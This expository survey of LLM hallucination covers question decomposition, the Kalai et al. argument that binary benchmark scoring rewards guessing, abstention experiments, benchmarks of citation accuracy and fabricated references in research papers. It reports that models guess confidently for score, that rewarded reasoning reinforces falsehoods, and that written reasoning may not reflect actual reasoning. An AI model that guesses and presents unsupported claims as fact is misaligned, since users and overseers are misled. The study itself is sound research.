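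When the sub-questions do not depend on one another, the system can search for all of them at once. For example, to find out whether Mars or Venus has more moons, it can look up each planet separately. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025) tested this approach on HotpotQA, a standard set of multi-hop questions. Splitting the questions raised the word-match score only from 31.3 to 32.3. Because the extra searches also bring in irrelevant passages, they added a reranker, a model that scores every passage against the original question. Splitting and reranking together scored 35.0, compared with 32.9 for reranking alone.

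Two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions rest on just two supporting facts, but the model in that test wrote five sub-questions for nearly all of them, the most its instructions allowed. It was not really working out which steps a question needed.

### More accurate answers

The case for decomposition is that it makes answers more accurate and errors easier to see. It can do either without the other. Madhwal and colleagues found that splitting a question into smaller ones barely changes the accuracy of the strongest recent models, but that a conflict between the answer built from the smaller questions and the direct answer is still a good sign of an error.

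Splitting a question makes each step easier but creates more steps that can go wrong. Suppose a model has probability d of being correct when it answers a question directly, and probability p of being correct on each of n steps when the question is split. If errors are independent and every step has to be right, splitting helps only when pⁿ > d. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, four steps must each succeed more than 88% of the time. At 90% per step, accuracy rises to 66%, but at 85% it falls to 52%. If combining the results counts as a fifth step, the accuracy required per step rises to just over 90%.

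Zhou and colleagues' results on GSM8K are consistent with this trade-off. They compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with a version of least-to-most prompting in which the model listed the sub-problems and solved them in a single reply:

| Steps in the expected solution | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
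| All problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Listing the sub-problems first helped on the longest problems and slightly hurt on the shortest. Both methods write out their reasoning, so the table shows only the effect of listing the sub-problems.

The gains were much larger on tasks that are easy to split. When the task was to join the last letters of twelve words, least-to-most prompting was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for chain of thought. The model rarely picked the wrong letter, and most of the remaining errors came from joining the letters, for instance by dropping one.

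The hard part of word problems was working out how to split them. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once a person had split the problem correctly. They remark that someone who knows how to split a problem has practically solved it. Examples of how to split one kind of problem did not work well for other kinds. A prompt that showed how to split mathematical problems did not help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where the model has to work out that the question calls for comparing the dates of Aristotle's life with the invention of the laptop.

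Some reported gains come from better extraction of the final answer rather than better reasoning. Chain-of-thought systems often find the answer by looking for the words "answer is", which fails when the model phrases its conclusion differently. When Khot, Trivedi and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning and pick out the answer, the score on GSM8K rose from 36% to 50.6%.

### Errors that are easier to see

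Wei, Wang and colleagues described a chain of thought as an "interpretable window" that suggests how a model might have reached its answer and where it went wrong, though they added that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind an answer. They also read 100 chains that Google's LaMDA model had written for GSM8K, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The reasoning was sound in 48 of the 50 chains with right answers, and the other two reached the right number by luck. Of the chains with wrong answers, 46% had nearly correct reasoning with one small fault, such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step. The rest contained serious misunderstandings or were incoherent.

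A reader can find and fix a small fault. In mathematics, this often takes only the problem and the written steps. A factual error is harder to spot. "The soloist is Eleanor Powell" looks as plausible as the correct statement, so the reader has to look it up. Writing the claim down still helps, because it turns a vague doubt about the final answer into a question that one search can settle. In a system like IRCoT, the relevant paragraph may already be in the collection.

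The checker can also be a model. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compares reward models trained on feedback for each step with ones trained only on final results. The first kind was much more reliable at judging solutions to mathematical problems. OpenAI cautions that it does not know how far this holds outside mathematics.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues note that a model can state a wrong fact and still answer correctly, or get every fact right and answer wrongly. Checking the steps can therefore raise false alarms and miss real errors. As Anthropic states, checking also requires the written reasoning to reflect the reasoning that actually produced the answer, and it does not always do so.

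## The case that training and scoring reward guessing

Retrieval and decomposition give a model a better chance of finding the right answer, but they do not determine what it does when it still lacks one. If it guesses, it will state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, trace these guesses to the way developers train and score models. Their 2025 preprint explains mathematically why pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. It attributes the many errors that remain after post-training to incentives. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version for the journal *Nature*, adds an experiment on four commercial models.

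### Why pretraining produces errors

The mathematical argument starts from the idea that writing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognizing one. A model gives every possible answer a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge by treating the answers it finds likely as valid and the rest as errors. The central theorem links the errors the model makes as a writer to those it makes as a judge. It uses these quantities:

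- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- p(x) is the probability of a text x in the body of writing from which the training text comes. The theorem assumes that this writing contains no errors.
- p̂(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to x.
- err is the model's error rate, the total probability it gives to texts in E.
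- err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the question "is it valid?". The judge accepts x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|. Half of its test cases come from the error-free writing, and half are random picks from E.
- δ measures a narrow kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the judge accepts, add up their probability under the model, and do the same under p. The difference between the two totals is δ.

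The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can accept a false text or reject a valid one, and the factor of 2 arises in both cases. A false text that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up 40% of the error-free writing, which lowers its test score by 20 points. If δ is small, the model also gives about 40% of its probability to texts that the judge rejects. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the 40% goes to false texts.

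For a birthday that the model never saw in training, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, each gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every reply, including the two valid ones, so it gets half its test wrong and δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

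A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be 1, because it would put all its probability on a reply that is absent from the error-free writing in this example. The theorem would then set no minimum error rate. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Under the theorem, a model can avoid such errors only by departing from the text it learned to imitate.

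Pretraining tends to push that departure, δ, towards zero. It adjusts the model to reduce cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which software scores a model's attempts and makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

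### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns. Birthdays have no pattern, so the model either saw the date or has to guess. To estimate how often it will have to guess, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate:

sr = |S| / N

N is the number of training examples, and S is the set of questions that those examples answer exactly once, not counting "I don't know" replies. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

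Although a model could memorize the facts that appear only once in its training text, counting them helps gauge the facts it has not seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if the training text mentions many people's birthdays only once, it probably leaves out many others.

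The full result includes several corrections, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question c. For birthdays it is 364, so this correction is about half a percentage point. The next term allows for chance in the sample. With a million training examples it is about 12 points, which cuts a minimum of 20% to less than 8%, and with 100 million it is about 1.5 points. The simple version of the rule therefore works only with a very large training set. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

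The singleton rate does not account for every error. Capital cities appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong, as expected. Books and papers also often appear repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They add that later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, one-off facts and calibration.

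Letter counting is another case of a poor model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Written reasoning can fix an error like this but cannot supply a fact, such as a birthday, that was missing from the training data.

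### Why the errors survive post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, and it does reduce some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers choose their data, methods and models partly by scores on benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever q is above zero.

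Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

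This is why they doubt that better hallucination tests will solve the problem. A developer who teaches a model to abstain may score higher on one such test but lower on all the benchmarks that customers and competitors watch.

### Stating the price of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of existing benchmarks, by adding a confidence target t to the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

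q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t.

Suppose a model searches for the year in which a small company was founded. The pages it finds disagree, and it is left 30% sure of its best guess. Under binary grading, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points and the model should abstain. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which does not match its own formula. The *Nature* version has 3.)

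| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 30% sure | When 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (binary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The example also shows why the preprint describes search and reasoning as "not panaceas". A better search might raise the model's confidence from 30% to 80%, high enough that the model should answer under a 75% target. But some searches will still fail, and binary grading rewards guessing when they do. Search also cannot make a model perfectly accurate, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

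Some national exams in India penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Researchers have also used such penalties to score language models, usually without stating them in the question. When the penalty is unstated, a model that abstains often does better if the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains does better if it is low, so no imperfect model is best at every level. When the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The *Nature* version calls such questions "open rubric". It also gives an equivalent scoring rule that may be easier to understand, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and abstaining earns t points.

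### What abstention costs in accuracy

To measure how much a model loses by abstaining, Kalai and colleagues tested a method on the full SimpleQA question set. The model answers twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

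| Model | Correct, ordinary answer | Correct, with agreement check | Wrong, ordinary answer | Wrong, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Every model gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. GPT-5 avoided about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 correct ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models. The check also misses any error that the model makes both times, and Tan and colleagues found that such errors are a growing share of larger models' mistakes.

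When the question stated the scoring, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the instructions were never to abstain, so the team changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points there therefore comes from having a second attempt. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models answered too often without the method, even though they were told the penalty. They all scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

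Two smaller OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking them by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini would rank first.

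When told to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. It gave about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions than it normally did, and about 56 more wrong ones, so its guesses on questions it would normally have declined were right only about a tenth of the time. Binary grading still counts this as an improvement, because it scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

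These experiments changed the prompts and how a system selects its answer, but not the training. They show that different scoring would favour more cautious systems, but they do not test whether training models under that scoring would reduce false statements in ordinary use.

### Falsehoods learned in post-training

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training fails to remove errors. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that it can also add new ones. They studied reinforcement learning for models that write out their reasoning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and software scores only the final answers. Training then makes the whole of each successful attempt more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. In their example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, retracts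 this, and gives the correct final answer, "Mount Everest". The reward for that answer also reinforces the sentence about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set was trivia, and the other covered stories and articles used in an earlier round of the models' training. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to pick false statements out of the rewarded reasoning and turn each into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood among the options. They tested copies of the model saved before and after the training step that rewarded the falsehood on these questions.

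The later copies chose the falsehood 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Retracting a falsehood changed the effect by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because the training method gives a correct attempt more weight when most attempts at the same question fail.

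Training that rewarded a falsehood also made the models less likely to reject it. In a version of the test where the correct choice was "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after this training. Further training did not undo the memorization, and a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point reduced it by only about half a point.

A rise of under five points is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a falsehood from a list may never write it in an ordinary answer. But roughly 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements, depending on the model and the questions. The same training raised the models' accuracy on test questions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

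Confidence targets would not fix this problem, because a correct final answer earns full marks at any target. The direct remedy is to score each sentence of the reasoning as well. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that this takes a lot of resources when the reasoning is long. They add that penalizing every false statement could make models less likely to try an idea and then drop it, even though doing so helps them in mathematics and programming.

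### Objections

The singleton theorem assumes that every fact is random, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues argue that more realistic conditions, such as several wordings for one fact or mistakes in the training text, should make errors more common. Their argument does not cover facts that are partly predictable. For example, a model can use a person's name to guess their country of birth better than chance. The theorem's minimum error rate also applies only to a model fresh from pretraining. A product that can search may look up a birthday that its model never saw, so the singleton rate does not predict the product's error rate.

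The examples also involve single questions with one right answer, while many users ask for a report. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they say it would be natural to count the falsehoods. By that standard, a model with a 75% target should refuse to write the thirty-claim report described earlier, because the report has only a 55% chance of being free of errors, even though each claim has a 98% chance of being correct. It would be more sensible to apply the target to each claim and leave out the doubtful ones, but binary grading gives no credit for that either. The theory also doesn't cover ambiguous questions. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong for that user, but the model can't tell that from the question.

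A more practical objection is that benchmarks may not be the main reason models guess. If customers prefer an assistant that always has an answer, developers have a commercial reason to build one, and new scoring rules would not change that. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues concerns benchmarks, so it cannot establish how strong this commercial pressure is. Some evidence suggests that developers will accept models that decline to answer despite this pressure. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and the company released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. That release also suggests that accuracy scores influence developers less than the incentive argument implies.

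Another difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. Even a model that abstains correctly when told the penalty for a wrong answer therefore has to estimate how serious a mistake would be. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong figure for the number of people a lift can carry could be dangerous.

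## Whether answers say what their cited sources say

Readers tend to take an answer's citations as evidence, but a citation can fail in two ways. A reference failure is a citation to a source that does not exist or that the answer describes wrongly. A content failure is a claim that its cited source does not support, whether or not the source is real. In the museum example, citing a leaflet the museum never printed is a reference failure. Answering "ten" and citing the real leaflet, which lists nine, is a content failure, even though ten is correct.

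A reader can catch most reference failures by looking up the source, but content failures take much longer to find. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims about research papers, which took around ten hours because the students first had to understand the papers.

### A benchmark that demands citations

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard, to measure both failures. It starts from 950 questions: 250 on law, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of AI tools for legal research. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that the defendant said, the night before an alleged assault, that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half are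 about papers with 5 to 30.

Each question opens a three-turn conversation, in which another model writes a follow-up question after the first and second answers. Every question except those on programming comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit costs, the team used 100 conversations on each of the three other subjects and picked up to five claims from each answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model.

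A judging program then searches for each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and records whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. The program agreed with the two students' joint verdicts on support 88% of the time. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the program instead checks them for invented packages, functions and arguments, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds any.

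The team tested two models both with and without web search. The table shows their hallucination rates.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
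| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. These averages combine shares of claims with shares of whole programming answers, so they are hard to interpret. Across the three subjects with citations, search cut the rate from 71% to 31% for Opus and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

In two cases the rate rose with search, by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. The programming rise came mostly from questions about the language Elixir. With samples of this size, chance could account for either rise. Opus improved with search on law, and GPT-5.2-thinking improved with it on programming, so the results don't show that search is useless for either subject.

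The rates without search are high partly because the task is artificial. Few people would ask a model to give exact references from memory, along with what each source says, on often obscure subjects. The rates with search better reflect ordinary use, but they come from two models from late 2025. Fan and colleagues tested Gemini only without search, because their judging program could not open the links that Gemini's search returned.

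More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting, 33.5% at the middle one and 25.7% at the highest. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources at higher reasoning settings, and Fan and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities for error.

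They also asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about ones they had made up. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize rewards guessing on questions about such works.

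### Real sources, unsupported claims

On research questions, search reduced reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content failures remained more common, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

These categories overlap, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. To find how often a model cites a real source for something it does not support, we can subtract the reference failures from the total hallucination rate:

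| Research questions | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that passed both checks, but it hardly changed the share whose cited paper was real but did not fully support the claim. When GPT-5.2-thinking gives a correct reference, the paper does not fully support the claim about half the time. For Opus, this happens about a quarter of the time.

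Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly in that format, which the models could not open from their search results, so the models could not check details that the judging program later looked for. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from using sources that are easier to open and read.

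Models also stray from documents they already have. The best model on the FACTS test that uses supplied documents scored only 74.2%. Google built the benchmark and a Google model tops it, which Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives as a reason for scepticism, though it credits the team with keeping part of the test private.

### Wrong references that come back

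In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. A model receives the whole conversation as input at every turn, so a false reference in its first answer is part of the input for its second. Fan and colleagues often saw models repeat the same wrong citation in later turns, and they argue that models build on their own mistakes.

Their counts suggest this explains only part of the rise. Without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 wrong first-turn references on research questions, or 20%, the highest share among seven models. Opus repeated 10 of 256, or 4%, and five of the seven repeated fewer than one in ten. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail, which is harder to get right. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing a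 single function.

### True claims that count as hallucinations

HalluHard's rules can fail claims that are true. In law, any wrong detail in a citation makes it a reference failure, and the judging program is not allowed to correct it. If an answer dates *Brown v. Board of Education* to 1955 instead of 1954, a lawyer will still find the case at once, but the claim counts as a hallucination. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it. The 30.2% average for Opus with search is therefore not the share of its statements that are false, which HalluHard cannot measure.

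Other rules lower the rates. The program extracts only claims with a citation, so it misses false statements without one. It also does not count a claim as a hallucination if a technical problem stops it from opening the source.

Counting a true claim as a hallucination because its cited source doesn't support it is easier to defend if citations are meant to let readers check claims. A reader who finds no support in the source can't tell whether the claim is false or just badly cited without researching the question independently. But a developer who wants to reduce false statements needs to know which of the two is more common, and a hallucination rate that combines them doesn't show this.

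### Dead links in deep research reports

A deep research agent is a system that plans, searches repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the links in such reports work, which is the least a reader can expect. The researchers' software requested each web address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a dead address stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must once have existed, and hallucinated if it had none.

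In a test of ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 research questions, between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's cited web addresses were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, every dead address was hallucinated. For OpenAI's deep research agent, about two-thirds of the dead addresses were stale, which suggests it had found real pages through an out-of-date index.

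Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. They suggest that an agent working through many steps may blend the addresses of pages it has read. But the 10.7% mostly reflects one product, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses. It invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 of the 113 it gave per question on average. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 addresses per question and invented one or two of them. Its rate of 3.5% was lower than that of every ordinary search model except two versions of Claude.

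The paper presents its rates of hallucinated addresses as lower bounds. This is doubtful, because the address of a real page also counts as hallucinated if the archive never saved that page.

A simple check lets larger models remove most dead links from their citations, but it doesn't catch working links to pages that don't support the claim. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks addresses, and had them correct their own citations while answering 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the final addresses, often because a website blocked it, but most of the 600 sampled from this group were live. The much smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that it had flagged.

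### Where the support gets lost

Finding the cause of an unsupported sentence is harder in a deep research system, because several agents may have handled the information. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. In each, a searcher extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes the chapters one at a time.

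The team first measured citation recall, the share of sentences in need of a citation whose cited sources support them. They then traced each unsupported sentence back through the system:

1. Compare the sentence with everything the orchestrator received.
2. If that material does not support the sentence, or the orchestrator mishandled the citations, attribute the error to the orchestrator and stop.
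3. Otherwise, find the passages behind the sentence and run the same check on the agent that wrote them.
4. Continue until an agent fails the check or the trail reaches an original web page.

Hirsch and colleagues call an error a hallucination if the agent's own input does not fully support the sentence. In the other errors, the agent relies on input that had no citation, leaves out the citation, or includes only some of the citations needed. The table gives the results for 20 research questions.

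| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Low citation recall can reflect either careless referencing or invented facts, depending on the system. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the sentences that their citations did not support had support elsewhere in the material that the agent received. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited the ID of an internal note instead of the web page behind the note. This lends some weight to the objection to HalluHard, since a large share of the sentences with failed citations in these two systems need not be false. In TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model for every job, the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it.

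The figure of 84.7% is surprising, because AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its own sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. The difference arises partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The order of the checks probably also contributes, because the tracing starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first failed check. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore covers errors where the orchestrator made the last mistake, and an earlier agent may have made one too. The method's error labels are also imperfect, matching human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

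Agents made far fewer mistakes when they worked on one page at a time. The error rate was 3.8% for extracts that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages and 0.9% for MS-Agent's summaries of single pages. When AI-Q's searcher summarized several pages together, 62.0% of its sentences contained mistakes. The underlying model also matters, since TrajectoryKit's summaries of single pages had an error rate of 14.9%.

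Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately. One gave the orchestrator extracts from web pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction, and report quality stayed about the same.

The paper calls these improvements substantial, but each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat better that the extracts improved citation precision, which measures whether the attached citations support their sentences. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, with standard errors of two to three points. After either change, about three in ten sentences that needed support still lacked it.

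### Fewer invented references in new models

Some current models invent far fewer references than ChatGPT did in 2023. That year, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the works did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the test on current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rarely invented a reference, but some other models still did.

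This was one of 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results for each finding and called it "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. By this rule, 22 findings had expired, including the one on invented references. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

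The problem described by an expired finding may still exist. A fifth of the original rate of invented references would still be 11%, and the fitted trend can hide differences between models. The low rates for the two named models are more direct evidence of progress. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, an account of *Nature*'s report on the work, says that the analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed.

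Walters and Wilder's figure measures whether cited works exist, so we can't infer from the improvement whether new models describe those works correctly. Queen and Zou classify two related problems, hallucinations in niche domains and invented software packages, as weakened but not expired, and HalluHard tests for both.

Invented references have become more common in published research. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The team found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. In a second study, which covered science, engineering and computing, the team found fake references in one of every 1,600 papers in 2023 and one of every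 435 in early 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

Estimates of the number of fabricated references vary widely. Topaz's team flagged 4,046 in biomedical papers published over about three years, counting a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all four databases they searched. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references from four large collections of papers, including the one Topaz's team used, and estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated.

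The number of invented references in published papers can grow even as new models invent fewer, because more researchers are writing with AI. Topaz points out that some authors use older models. Publication also typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission, so papers from early 2026 reflect the models of 2025. Topaz's team has not ruled out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

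At the time of the biomedical audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than that of other papers. Yin warns that AI systems draw on this literature, so a search can now lead a model to a real paper that cites nonexistent work.

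## What happens when sources are incomplete, outdated or false

Some answers would be false even if every link worked and every claim matched its source, because the documents that a search returns can omit the fact needed to answer the question, be out of date, or contain false statements. For example, if a museum opens at ten but its old leaflet lists nine, a model that answers "nine" and cites the leaflet makes no citation error, but a visitor who relies on that answer will arrive an hour early.

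### Documents that do not settle the question

A search program returns the best matches in its index, even if none of them contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study from Google, separates this problem from the problem of misreading. A model looks at each question with its retrieved documents and labels them "sufficient" if a reader could infer the answer from them, and "insufficient" otherwise. In one version, the labelling model sees only the question and the documents, not the correct answer. (The appendix prints that version with the two definitions swapped, presumably by mistake.)

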